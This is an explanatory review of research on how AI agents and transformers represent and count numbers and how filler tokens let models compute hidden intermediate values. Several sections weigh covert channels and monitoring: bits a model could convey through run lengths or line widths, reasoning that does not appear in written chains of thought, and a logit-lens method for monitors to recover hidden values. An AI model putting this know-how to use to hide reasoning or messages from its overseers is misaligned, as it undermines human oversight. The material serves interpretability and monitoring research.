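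The agents divided the number line into ranges and gave each range a word. The words became vaguer as numbers grew. Under two of the reward rules, a word centred on ten had a typical spread of about three. Mundurukú, an Amazonian language in which most number words are approximate, shows a similar pattern. Carlsson and colleagues trained 6,000 pairs for each condition, so their results are much less likely to be due to chance than those of the other experiments. Their agents' words for ranges also make the reused label for five look more reasonable. A language with words for one, two, three and "more than three" also uses one word for several numbers, and it works well if its speakers rarely need to tell large numbers apart.

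In *Learning Efficient Recursive Numeral Systems via Reinforcement Learning*, Silvi, Thomas and colleagues (2024) gave their agents much more structure, starting them with a grammar that builds numbers from digits and multipliers, as English builds 27 from 2 × 10 + 7. The speaker turned each expression into a message of the same length. Between rounds of training, the program slightly altered the set of digits and multipliers, and the speaker kept whichever version communicated better. Silvi and colleagues ran this process twice from each of eight awkward systems, using numbers up to 50. The agents moved towards systems that balance a small vocabulary against short expressions.

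Message length carries some information about the number in this design because the researchers built in that link. With ten as the multiplier, 7 takes one symbol, while 27 and 42 each take five, so length carries much less information than it would in a tally.

### An agent that keeps its own record

One-to-one marks did appear when an agent had to keep a running total outside itself. In *Self-Communicating Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Develop External Number Representations*, Sabathiel, Petruzzellis and colleagues (2022) gave an agent with no internal memory a strip of ten cells, each of which it could turn black or white. At the end of each round, the agent could see only the strip and had to give the number of objects, from 0 to 9, so the strip was in effect a message from the agent to itself.

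When all the objects appeared at once, the agents developed a different pattern for each number, with no visible relation between the patterns. When the objects appeared one at a time, agents with the same strip made one mark per object. This is because an agent without memory can learn how many objects came before only from the strip, and it can add a mark without first working out the current count.

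One weakness of the comparison is that the arbitrary patterns may be partly due to a shortage of time. When all the objects were on display, a round lasted three steps with one action per step, so the agent could not make nine marks. Rounds with flashes lasted longer, with a pause of two or three steps after each flash. Sabathiel and colleagues analysed five trained models for each set-up.

They also replaced the strip with a simple abacus, on which the agent could only slide beads. Agents with the abacus needed less training to learn numbers above five, probably because adding one takes the same movement whatever the total. In principle, such an agent could also record numbers above nine, though it would have no words for them.

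### Room to write

People often tally when they can choose how many marks to make. Holt, Fan and Barner (2023), in *Creating ad hoc graphical representations of number*, asked pairs of people to communicate the number of animals in a picture, from one to eight, by drawing without numerals. People often drew one mark per animal, and the marks no longer looked like animals. Mihai and colleagues also ran a drawing version of their game, but their sender had to draw the same number of straight lines for every picture, so it could not draw one line per dot.

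Another reason the people tallied is that they could already count and could assume their partners could too, so one mark per animal needed no explanation. A pair of networks starts without this shared knowledge and gets many rounds of feedback in which to agree on labels.

People look for more compact codes when space is short. In *Math Takes Two*, Cooper and Cooper (2026) asked ten pairs of people to describe arrays of shapes in messages of at most eight characters, using an alphabet of eight characters. Most pairs reserved particular positions for the kind of shape, the number of rows and the number of columns. These codes tended to fail when the shapes or numbers no longer fit in the space. One pair wrote the total in base 3 and answered every test question about unfamiliar shapes or numbers correctly.

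Agents that must handle new numbers therefore have a reason to use a system, and a tally is the simplest one. Digits express the same numbers in less space but are harder to invent. In *Emergent Communication for Numerical Concepts Generalization*, Zhou, Hao and colleagues (2024) got agents to communicate about quantities they had not met in training, after teaching them a basic sense of number and then arithmetic.

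Most of these experiments use small numbers and few training runs, and several did not let agents use a tally. Even so, a long string of identical symbols from trained agents is weak evidence that they are counting something. It is more reasonable to suspect counting if items reach an agent one at a time and it can keep the total only in its own output.

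## How a transformer keeps count of tokens and characters

Two language models can use a run of repeated tokens to communicate a number only if one can write a run of the intended length and the other can tell how long it is. Most of the agents in the signalling games were small networks trained only to play their game, whereas language models learn from ordinary text. Some language models count well enough to wrap lines at a fixed width, but the typical model loses count at about 50 identical items.

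### Counting with an average

In each layer of a transformer, several attention heads collect information from earlier positions. A head gives every position a score, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the positions' vectors. The usual conversion, softmax, gives position i the weight

exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

where sᵢ is its score and the sum runs over all the positions.

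An average is an awkward tool for counting, because the average of five identical vectors is the same as the average of fifty. A start marker gets round this. Suppose a text consists of a marker followed by n identical tokens, and a head gives all of them the same score s. The marker's weight is then

exp(s) / ((n + 1) · exp(s)) = 1/(n + 1)

If the marker's vector has a 1 in some dimension where the other tokens' vectors have a 0, the head's output in that dimension is 1/(n + 1), and later layers can compute n from it.

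The marker gets a weight of 0.200 with 4 tokens and 0.167 with 5, a difference that is easy to detect. The weight is 0.0100 with 99 tokens and 0.0099 with 100, a difference over 300 times smaller. The difference between the weights for n and n + 1 tokens is 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)), so it shrinks roughly with the square of the count.

A head can even out the gaps by giving more weight to the marker. If the marker counts for as much as γ ordinary tokens, its weight becomes γ/(n + γ). With γ = 100, the weights for 99 and 100 tokens are 0.5025 and 0.5000, about 25 times as far apart as before, while those for 4 and 5 move closer together. Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) analysed this method in *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, using a model with one layer, one head and no positional information. If the model reads the count off a single direction and rounds it, counting correctly up to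 L requires γ to grow with the square of L and the largest of the model's vectors to grow in proportion to L. A suitable normalization step after attention reduces that growth to L^(3/4). Storing a separate output vector for every possible count avoids the growth but takes more storage, and in their constructions the margin between right and wrong answers shrinks as L increases.

### Where Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks a line

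Lines in old emails, source code and court rulings often have a fixed maximum width, so a model that predicts such text must also predict the line breaks. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, predicts them.

The model receives a list of tokens that doesn't show how many letters each one has or where the margin is. In one example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line has reached 42. Adding a space and the word "tin" would bring it to 46, but a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so "aluminum" has to go on the next line. The right prediction depends on the length of the current line, the width of earlier lines and the length of the coming word.

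Gurnee and colleagues rewrapped a variety of prose at line widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability by the third line. To find the character count inside the model, they averaged the residual streams at an early layer for all tokens at the same character position in a line. The 150 averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 percent of the variation among them.

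A curve can keep neighbouring character counts apart without needing very large vectors, much as a coiled spring fits a long wire into a small box. On a straight line, each extra character would move the vector one step further, so steps large enough to tell apart would make the vector for 150 characters enormous. Even so, probes that estimated the character count after layer 1 had a typical error of 5 characters. Gurnee and colleagues also found ten components of the model's activity that each respond to a range of positions, such as 35 to 55 characters, and these ranges widen as the line gets longer.

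The previous line break acts like a start marker for the count. For the first few tokens of a line, a counting head attends only to the line break, and then it spreads its attention over recent tokens. The share of attention that stays on the line break therefore gives a rough token count. The head's output converts this to characters at about four per token, with a correction if the recent tokens are longer or shorter than average. Different heads start spreading their attention at different points in the line, so no single head has to distinguish all the counts, and their outputs add up to the curve.

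The model then compares this count with the line width, which it stores at the line-break tokens. An attention score depends on how well a query vector from the current position matches a key vector from an earlier one. Some heads rotate the two curves so that the query for a given count best matches the key for a slightly larger width. These heads attend strongly to the previous line break when the current line is almost full, whatever the width. Several heads with different offsets can together distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, which one head alone could not. Near the end of the network, the remaining space and the length of the next word vary in almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. This boundary scores 0.91 on real text, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

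These findings are evidence that the count is present, and two interventions show that the model uses it. Gurnee and colleagues first erased the dimensions that hold the character count at one early layer. Haiku's predictions got much worse where the next token was a line break, and changed little elsewhere. In the "aluminum" example, they then replaced the internal state for 42 characters with the average state for other counts. This changed whether the model predicted a line break, even when they changed only the six dimensions.

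Knowing the mechanism also helped the researchers disrupt it. Some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@", which marks the start of a section in records of code changes. When they inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" text without changing the line's length, it disrupted the model's prediction of a line break. They tried 180 two-character strings in the same places. Most had a moderate effect and usually left the line break as the top prediction. Most of the few that severely disrupted the prediction were also code symbols or delimiters. Doubled characters were no more disruptive than pairs of different ones, so the repetition in "@@" was not the cause.

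Haiku can therefore pick up a width from earlier text and reproduce it. A sender choosing among the 28 widths in this test could convey at most log₂ 28, or 4.8 bits, per document, and less if word boundaries made two widths produce the same breaks. Nothing suggests that models use line width this way. The detailed account of the mechanism comes from a single model. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up on openly available models, reports that size alone does not determine how well a model predicts line breaks.

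### Theoretical limits on longer counts

A line break can often be right even if the count is off by a character or two. Reading a tally exactly is harder. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transformers need glasses!* that, under certain conditions, it becomes impossible for long enough sequences. They compare a sequence with a copy that has its last token repeated once more. As the two sequences get longer, the vectors from which the model predicts the next token become arbitrarily close. The proof assumes softmax attention and positional information that fades to nothing with distance.

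A model with unlimited numerical precision could still tell the two sequences apart, but real models round their numbers. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the marker weights 1/(n + 1) for some neighbouring counts become identical once n passes about 180. Barbero and colleagues measured the effect in Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. For strings of ones, the difference between the two vectors was near the limit of precision at a length of about 50. When the digits varied, the vectors stayed distinct at greater lengths. In a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit also kept them distinct.

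The result depends on the kind of attention. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) replaces softmax with a function that can give some positions a weight of exactly zero, and constructs an example in which the difference stays at about 0.354 at any sequence length. This shows that transformers can avoid the collapse, though it doesn't help a model that uses softmax.

In *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) consider the more general task of counting how often the last token occurs in a text that may contain many others. If the model's vectors have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens, each token can have its own dimension, and one head can build a histogram of the whole text. With fewer dimensions, the tokens' vectors overlap and the histogram becomes unreliable. A head can instead attend only to copies of the last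 token, so that each of c copies gets a weight of 1/c. But c is hard to recover when it is large, because the weights for neighboring counts are close together, as with the marker weights. Yehudai and colleagues prove that the small network that converts 1/c to c must grow in proportion to the length of the text.

They also give a limit for transformers of any depth. For a vocabulary of m tokens and vectors of d dimensions, there is always some text of N + 1 tokens on which the error is at least

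N/2 − C / (m^(1/d) − 1)

where C depends on the size of the weights and the number of heads and layers. The bound gets stricter as the vocabulary grows, because m^(1/d) increases with m. (The paper has a slip here, stating that m^(1/d) approaches 1, but its conclusion survives.) For large models the bound is weak. With a vocabulary of 128,000 and 3,000 dimensions, 1/(m^(1/d) − 1) is about 255, and C can grow exponentially with the number of layers, so the formula may rule out nothing at realistic lengths.

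In the same paper's experiments, transformers with 16 to 64 dimensions counted worse as the vocabulary grew, and those trained on sequences of 50 tokens failed on longer ones. Yehudai and colleagues also tested four language models with two to four billion parameters on lists of up to 30 numbers. Errors rose with the length of the list, though much less for two models trained heavily on code, mathematics or synthetic logic problems. But the lists contained at most eight different numbers, far fewer than the thousands of dimensions in these models, so this test provides little evidence about the vocabulary threshold. For a run of one repeated token, length is a more relevant obstacle than vocabulary size.

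More encouragingly, Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) show in *The Counting Power of Transformers* that transformers can in principle test any combination of polynomial inequalities in the token counts, such as whether the square of the number of As exceeds the number of Bs. Such results establish that suitable weights exist but don't establish that training will find them, so only experiments can show how far a particular model counts.

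### How far current models count

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked 205 language models to count the identical items in delimited strings such as "a, a, a". They define a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it gives the exact number more often than not. The median capacity was 50 and the highest was 627. Accuracy usually stayed close to perfect and then collapsed within a narrow range of lengths. Claude Fable 5, for example, was right at nearly every length up to 317 and failed soon afterwards.

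A model that can distinguish 50 run lengths can receive log₂ 50, or 5.6 bits, from a run, and one that can distinguish 627 can receive 9.3 bits. Even the best model would therefore get less from a run than the 16.6 bits of a single freely chosen token. How far a model can count also depends on the symbols. One leading model counted the letter a up to 89 when the letters were separated by commas, but only up to 19 when they were separated by section signs (§).

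When counts exceeded the models' capacity, some of their wrong answers were round numbers, as in Barbero and colleagues' earlier tests, where Gemini 1.5 answered "100" far more often than anything else. Others were off by a constant amount. In one test, Gemini 3.7 Flash made 47 errors past its limit, and 32 of those answers were exactly 100 too low. The last digit stayed correct throughout, so a receiver that used only that digit would still have got the message.

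Writing out a chain of thought helps some models count and hurts others. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) argues that it makes perfect counting possible under ideal conditions, because the model can write down a running total and add one at each step. But when Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning switched on and off, some gained or lost a lot of capacity and the median change was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. Dai and Fan argue that a written total helps only if the model can find its place in the list again, which is hard when the items are identical. Their explanation fits an error Yehudai and colleagues observed in Gemma 2, which went through a list item by item and counted a "2" that was not there.

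Writing a text of an exact length is difficult too. *TASE* (2025), a benchmark that includes requests for a set number of words, found that the better models of the time did well on requests for fewer than about 25 words but got worse rapidly beyond that. Dai and Fan asked two newer models to copy a string of repeated items, and both began to make mistakes after a few hundred items. A sender using exact run lengths would therefore have trouble producing long runs, even if the receiver could count them.

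### Counts that are present but unused

A model can give a wrong count even when its internal states contain information about the right one. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) gave five small open models a list that repeated the word "apple" ten times. Llama 3.2 1B answered 8 and the 3B version answered 14, but probes could read the length of the list from the internal states of both with high accuracy. Venkatesh traced the wrong answers to feed-forward blocks late in the network, which shift the output towards a fixed number.

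Both halves of this account warrant caution. The probes were trained on prompts that differed only in the number of repeated words, so they could have succeeded by detecting the position of the last token, without any count of apples. Removing the suspected block from the 1B model never produced the right answer for ten apples or any other length tested. In the 3B model, replacing the block's output with an average moved the answer from 14 to 11, which is better evidence that the block contributes to the error. Putting commas, new lines or vertical bars between the words corrected that model's count.

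Dai and Fan found a similar gap in six larger open models. A probe gave the exact count between 69 and 96 percent of the time in early layers and did worse in the last layer. When the true count exceeded the models' capacity, the probe's early-layer reading still rose with it, while the last-layer reading fell. Changing the readable count at the final token had essentially no effect on the answer, but in three of the models, shifting it at all the item positions halfway through the network changed the answer. The number a probe reads at one position may therefore be a by-product, even when the model uses related information elsewhere.

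### Lengths that a model has yet to write

A model's internal states can also be used to predict the length of a response before it begins. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained small probes on the states of models with seven or eight billion parameters, taken just before the first token of the response. For chat models, the predicted lengths correlated strongly with the number of tokens the models went on to write. The correlation was weaker in base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. Other probes predicted which animal a model would put in a story, or which option it would choose after explaining its reasoning.

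A probe could predict the length of a response by recognising the type of request, since a request for an essay usually gets a longer answer than a request for a capital city. This is a simpler explanation than planning, the term Dong and colleagues use. Their probes also worked, though less accurately, on prompts from a different dataset, which rules out some accidents of one dataset but not this explanation. Sampling the same prompt many times wouldn't settle the question either, because the internal state before the first token is the same each time and so can't show which samples will be long.

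It is easier to read from a model's activations how much it has already written than how much it will write. *LARFT* (2026), which trains models to follow length instructions, probed for the length of the response at its first and last tokens. At the first token, the final length was readable mainly in deep layers. At the last token, it was readable from about layer 2, as expected if the token's position alone is enough.

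A probe may detect a plan that never appears in the text, and a model's own statement of its plan may be wrong. When Dong and colleagues asked chat models to estimate the length of their answers in tokens before writing them, the estimates were far less accurate than the probes. Base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the actual lengths. The comparison may slightly understate the models' accuracy, because the researchers checked each estimate against an answer generated separately without the request for an estimate, which may itself change the length, but the gap is still large. A monitor with access to the internal states could predict a long answer in advance, while one that sees only text has to rely on the model's statements or wait for the finished response.

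It is also unclear whether the models use the information that the probes find. Dong and colleagues leave this question open, but the line-break study suggests a way to test it. Researchers could keep the prompt the same, replace the part of the state that predicts a short response with the part that predicts a long one, and see whether the response gets longer.

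## Runs of dots that help a model find the answer

Ten dots between a question and its answer give a transformer ten more positions at which to compute, although the dots are the same for every question. In 2023, researchers found no benefit from such filler tokens in most of the models they tested. By 2025, several leading models answered more questions correctly with filler than without it. In 2026, researchers read some of the values that two open models compute at the dots.

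### The first tests

Written reasoning usually improves a model's answers, but the words might matter less than the extra tokens. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this by replacing a 175-billion-parameter model's reasoning with a run of "..." tokens. The runs ranged from zero tokens to the length of the longest of 100 chains of thought for the same question. The dots did not raise accuracy on any of the eight sets of multiple-choice questions and lowered it slightly on some, perhaps because the model had rarely seen such text.

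The dots had little chance to help on most of these question sets, because even real reasoning made little difference there. It added 15 points on algebra word problems but less than 5 on each of the other seven sets, and it lowered accuracy on one of those. The algebra problems are therefore the best test of whether dots help. In *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, Sachan (2023) also found no benefit for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2, though filler tokens did improve GPT-4's performance on some tasks.

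### Small transformers that learn to use dots

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that transformers can learn to use filler. They used a problem called 3SUM, in which the model gets a list of digit strings and must say whether any three of them add up to zero in every position, keeping only the last digit of each sum. For the list 01, 10, 73, 27 the answer is yes, because the first digits of 10, 73 and 27 add up to 10 and so do the second digits, which leaves 00.

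One way to solve the problem is to add up every pair and look for a third item that completes it. Here 73 and 27 give 90, and 10 completes it. With dots, the model can process the pairs in parallel. At each dot's position, it adds one pair in one layer and looks for a matching third item in the next. At the answer position, it then checks whether a match was found at any dot.

Pfau and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 34 million parameters on ten million examples. Half of the examples wrote out the pairwise sums, and the other half replaced them with dots. On lists of 12 items with three digits each, the model got every answer right with dots. A model trained to answer immediately got 66 percent right, which is close to guessing, even with five times as many training steps. The researchers then froze most of the model that used dots, retrained only its last attention layer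 and gave it fewer dots. With 60 percent of the dots, it got 98 percent right. There were originally about twice as many dots as pairs, so this result fits the idea that the model processes one pair at each dot.

Models had difficulty learning to use the dots. Those trained on dots alone did no better than models without them. Pfau and colleagues also trained models on written reasoning in which later steps depend on earlier ones, such as checking the second digits of a triple only if the first digits sum to zero. In eight of nine training runs, these models gained nothing from dots. Most human reasoning has this step-by-step form, so there was little reason to expect ordinary text to teach a language model to use filler.

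### More room but no more steps

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a fixed number of sequential steps before it produces a token. Dots add positions that the same layers process in parallel. Written reasoning also adds sequential steps, because the model feeds each word it writes back into the first layer, so later steps can build on a result from the top layer. Dots can't pass on results this way because every dot is the same.

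Complexity theory makes this limit precise. A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can solve with a size that grows no faster than some power of the input length n. Each gate in these circuits checks whether enough of its inputs are on. Adding n² dots lengthens the input to n + n² tokens, and a power of that is still bounded by a power of n. The circuit gets larger but no deeper, so Pfau and colleagues conclude that the model stays within TC⁰. Theorists believe that some simple-looking problems lie outside this class, such as deciding whether a route connects two points in a network. If so, a model can't solve these problems with dots, though it can with enough written reasoning.

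Dots can still help with problems inside the class. The 3SUM question has the form "there is an x, a y and a z such that", which nests three quantifiers. Given nᵏ dots and suitable information about position, a transformer can assign each combination of k items to its own dot and check all the combinations at once. Theorists conjecture that a transformer without dots cannot solve such problems when the nesting is deep enough.

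These results concern inputs that grow without limit. A large model has dozens of layers, so it can perform several dependent steps in a single pass, and filler may help it do them more reliably.

### Gains without special training

Goyal and colleagues (2024) trained models with a special pause token that gives them extra positions before an answer. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that models trained with pause tokens from the start improved on a range of benchmarks, while introducing the tokens only in a later round of training gave mixed results.

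Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, found that several newer models benefit from filler without any such training. The models had to answer 907 fairly easy competition problems without writing out any reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 got 45.2 percent right, and adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after the problem in the prompt raised this to 51.0 percent. Dots and "lorem ipsum" worked about as well. On generated arithmetic problems, adding the numbers from 1 to 100 raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 46.8 to 58.7 percent.

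The prompt told the model that the filler would give it extra space to process the problem, so this encouragement alone might have improved its accuracy. Greenblatt tested this by keeping the explanation and removing the filler, and accuracy was 45.8 percent, almost the same as with neither. With the filler but no explanation, accuracy was 50.4 percent, so the improvement came from the filler tokens.

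Repeating the problem also helped. Given five copies of each problem, Opus 4.5 solved 51.2 percent of the competition problems, and repetition tended to help weaker models more than filler did. Claude 3 Opus, then well over a year old, was the earliest of the tested models to show a measurable gain from repetition.

Repetition probably helps because a transformer reads from left to right. When it processes the first words of a problem, it can't use anything that comes later, but when it processes a second copy, it can use the whole of the first. For example, Pfau and colleagues had a model count pairs of numbers that sum to zero, after a shift had disguised the digits, and only the last token of the problem identified the shift. Without filler, the best of five models got 78.7 percent right. With the numbers repeated after that last token, interspersed with dots, the best got 93.6 percent,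 close to the 95.1 percent for written reasoning. Restating a question before answering can therefore help a model work out the answer, even if the repetition looks like wasted tokens.

Filler improved Opus 4.5's score on the competition problems only about an eighth as much as real reasoning did. With up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, the model solved 90.6 percent of them. Greenblatt's problems involve a lot of arithmetic, so the results don't show whether filler helps with other kinds of tasks.

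### Four tasks and two open models

Greenblatt had no access to the internal states of models like Opus 4.5, so Brauer and colleagues studied two large models with public weights, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They used four kinds of question that each require a hidden intermediate value.

1. One fact plus a given number, such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93.
2. The sum of two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon.
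3. A letter in a name that the model must first work out, such as the last letter of the capital of Haryana.
4. A system of equations with made-up variable names. If bec = 50 and cad = 2bec − 21, for example, what is 2cad − 29? The model must get from 50 to 100, then to 79, 158 and finally 129, while ignoring other variables that play no part.

Each prompt contained five solved examples with filler and told the model to answer at once. These are the percentages of correct answers without filler and with one of the better filler conditions:

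| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | 54 → 72 | not reported |
| Sum of two facts | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 |
| Letter in a name | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| System of equations | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 |

Kimi K2 had an easier version of the equations, so the two models' scores on the last task are not comparable. On the sum of two facts, counting filler changed 135 of DeepSeek V3's 1,500 answers from wrong to right. Its overall gain was small, so many other answers must have changed from right to wrong.

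Dots, numbers in order and letters in order helped by similar amounts. On the one-fact task, scrambled numbers or letters helped about 10 points less. As the filler got longer, accuracy rose, levelled off and eventually fell. Filler before the question gave no benefit, which is consistent with the model using those positions to work on a question it has already read.

The filler also helped when a model wrote it. Brauer and colleagues asked Kimi K2.5, a successor trained to reason in writing, to produce 25 filler items and then answer a system of equations. In the attempts that followed the format, accuracy rose from 28.7 percent without filler to 39.2 percent with dots and 45.8 percent with counting. But only 927 of 1,300 attempts followed it. In the rest, the model mostly skipped the dots, and in 7 percent of all attempts it wrote the wrong number of them.

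Discarding attempts in this way can distort a comparison. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write its own counting filler before arithmetic problems, but about 60 percent of its outputs contained real reasoning instead. The model tends to do this on harder problems, so discarding those outputs leaves an easier set of problems. Accuracy on that set was 67.4 percent, compared with 57 to 58 percent when the researchers prevented the model from reasoning in words. Only 1 percent of Kimi K2.5's attempts contained explicit reasoning, so its results are probably less biased.

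### Where 74, 6 and 80 appear

Tungsten has atomic number 74 and carbon has 6, so the answer to the question about tungsten and carbon is 80. To find out where a model holds such numbers, Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens. A transformer normally converts the residual stream into a ranking of possible next tokens only after its last layer. The logit lens applies the same conversion at earlier layers and at any position. If "74" ranks first at a dot, the residual stream there contains something that the model's output step would convert to "74".

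With ten dots, the two atomic numbers and their sum showed up in different places in DeepSeek V3. Brauer and colleagues checked which number ranked highest at each place for 244 sums that the model got right. The first atomic number was clearest at layer 50 of the label "Filler:", just before the dots, where it ranked highest in 78.7 percent of cases. The second was clearest at layer 51 of one of the dots (57.8 percent), and the sum was clearest at layer 59 of the answer position (88.5 percent). For the tungsten question, one would therefore expect 74 at the start of the filler, 6 further along and 80 just before the answer.

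The two atomic numbers are clearest at almost the same layer but at different positions, and their sum appears several layers later. The model seems to look up both facts in parallel, much as the small transformers handled pairs of numbers, and then add them. Without filler, the sum was still easy to read at the answer position, but the two atomic numbers were fainter and less clearly separated.

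The results were similar for the systems of equations. With dots, the intermediate values appeared across the filler in the same order of depth as when the model answered immediately. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value instead appeared just before the model wrote it down. Filler therefore seems to spread the model's usual single pass over more positions, as the theory would suggest.

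When DeepSeek V3 got a sum wrong, both atomic numbers were usually still readable, but the correct sum was almost absent. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the model retrieved the facts and failed to add them. The missing sum is weak evidence for this, since a model about to give a wrong answer will rank the wrong number highest near its output. The readable atomic numbers are better evidence that retrieval worked. For capital cities, the hidden name was harder to read when the answer was wrong, so some of those errors were probably retrieval failures.

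Attention patterns suggest that much of the information passes from the question to the filler and from there to the answer. On the one-fact task without filler, the answer position gave at most 15.8 percent of its attention to the question, and most of the rest went to the instructions and solved examples. With filler, attention to the question fell to 3 or 4 percent at the same layer, while the filler got 13 percent with 10 dots and 18 percent with 100. The filler positions attended to the question and to one another.

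### Transplants between questions

A number that can be read from the model's internal state at a dot may still play no part in the answer. To test whether it does, Brauer and colleagues ran the model on a donor question and a target question, then replaced the target's KV cache entries at the filler positions with the donor's, leaving the text unchanged. The KV cache is where a transformer stores two vectors, a key and a value, for every earlier position in each layer so that later positions can attend to them.

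Suppose the donor's sum is gold plus carbon (79 + 6 = 85) and the target's is tungsten plus carbon. If the answer depends on what the model stores at the filler positions, the transplant should make 85 more likely. In 405 such pairs, with 50 dots, the donor's answer rose from 88th to 18th place among the possible next tokens. The logit lens had shown the first number at 12 of the 53 filler positions, and transplanting only those 12 produced 93 percent of that rise. Transplanting the other 41 raised the donor's answer by only 12 places, so the logit lens had identified the positions that mattered.

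The model gave the donor's answer outright in only 7.4 percent of these pairs, and in 2.8 percent when the second number differed instead of the first. On the one-fact task with 100 dots, the rate was 13 percent, and 22 percent among pairs where the donor had been right and the target wrong. On the systems of equations, the transplant changed the target's answer in 34.7 percent of pairs but produced the donor's answer in only 6.4 percent.

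The model can still attend to the original question, so the filler contributes to the answer but doesn't determine it, which helps explain these low rates. After a transplant, the question still points to tungsten while the filler carries traces of gold, and the mixture often leads to an answer that fits neither.

### Gains that differ between models

Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models with 17 kinds of filler and found that the benefit varied widely. Counting to 100 raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on four-digit multiplication from 71.8 to 81.8 percent and also helped it on a separate arithmetic task. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 7 points on multiplication and nothing on arithmetic, and GLM-5 showed no significant gain on either. GPT-5.5 already scored above 98 percent on both without filler, so these tasks leave little room to measure a benefit in newer models.

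Filler sometimes makes answers less accurate. In Greenblatt's tests, counting to 100 lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on arithmetic from 53.2 to 31.8 percent, while repeating the problem raised it to 68.3 percent. Baherwani and colleagues found that lists of animals reduced Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on multiplication from 90.6 percent to zero, because the model wrote at length instead of using the short answer format.

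One of their experiments also suggests that filler doesn't always work as a workspace. They gave Qwen3-235B multiplication problems with no solved examples, and counting filler raised its accuracy from 57.3 to 60.9 percent. They then blocked the filler positions from attending to anything before them, so the filler could no longer contain any information about the problem. Accuracy was still 60.7 percent. The benefit here must come from something else, such as a change in how the model distributes its attention. However, the gain was small and the result concerns one model, whereas DeepSeek V3 nearly doubled its score on systems of equations and the transplants moved specific answers, so filler probably helps in more than one way.

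Training did little to strengthen the effect. When Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B on multiplication with rewards for correct answers, it soon settled on writing lists of colours, fruits and words from the NATO alphabet ("alpha bravo charlie") before its answers. These lists gave it almost no advantage over answering without filler. Training can therefore produce a habit that serves little purpose but might lead a monitor to suspect a secret message.

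### Reading the hidden values

Researchers need to know which number to look for in the logit lens heatmaps, but a monitor usually won't have that information. Brauer and colleagues therefore developed a method that needs no correct answers and no training.

1. Run the model on many questions of the same type and apply the logit lens at every filler position in the second half of the network.
2. Subtract each token's average probability across the questions, which removes tokens that come up regardless of the question.
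3. Add up the remaining scores over all layers and positions, and keep the 50 tokens with the highest totals.
4. Give this list, without the question or the model's answer, to another language model, which acts as a judge and names the hidden values.

In one example, the list included the Chinese character for boron, "Neptune", "93", "5" and "Np", the symbol for neptunium. Boron has atomic number 5 and neptunium 93, so the judge could match the names to the numbers.

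Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as the judge, included the hidden value in its top two guesses, or both values for the sum of two facts, in 82 to 94 percent of cases, depending on the task and model. DeepSeek V3 had both the lowest rate, on sums of two facts, and the highest, on one-fact questions. Without a judge, the values were among the two highest-ranked tokens of the right type in 35 to 85 percent of cases.

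A judge might do well by guessing from what it knows about such tasks, so Brauer and colleagues ran several controls. When they gave the judge the list from a different question, its accuracy fell to around 1 percent. When they removed everything except numbers from the lists for sums of two facts, accuracy for DeepSeek V3 fell from 82.3 to 36.4 percent, about the same as with no judge. When they kept the words but replaced the two correct numbers with random ones, accuracy was 39.2 percent, which suggests that the judge can sometimes supply an atomic number from the element's name alone. To do well, though, it evidently needs both the names and the numbers.

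The systems of equations are a cleaner test because their made-up variables and random numbers offer no such clues. The main intermediate value (79 in the example above) was among the top two numbers 82 percent of the time, and using the judge did not improve this result. Other steps were harder to find; for instance, the first product (100 in the example) was in the top two only 11 percent of the time.

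These rates come from questions that the models answered correctly, and the judge's instructions stated whether to look for one number, two numbers or a name. Anyone who saw the questions could work out the hidden values without looking inside the model. That makes the tasks suitable for checking the method, but a real monitor would be looking for things the prompt does not reveal. A goal or an intention may not correspond to any single token, and the logit lens can miss information that the model stores in a form unrelated to its vocabulary. The models also weren't trying to hide anything. The method requires access to a model's internal states, so outsiders cannot apply it to closed models such as Claude or GPT.

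### Why the dots are not a message

The number of dots can affect whether a model gets the right answer, but the dots do not reveal it. If 50 dots follow every question, the dots after "tungsten plus carbon" are identical to those after "gold plus carbon". The dots therefore have zero mutual information with the answer, and even an ideal reader who saw only the dots could do no better than guess.

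The information is in the vectors that the model computes at the dots. The transplants confirm this, since they changed answers without changing any visible tokens. If someone copied only the dots into a new conversation, the 74 and the 6 would be lost, because the model would have no question from which to compute them. It would compute them again if the question were copied too.

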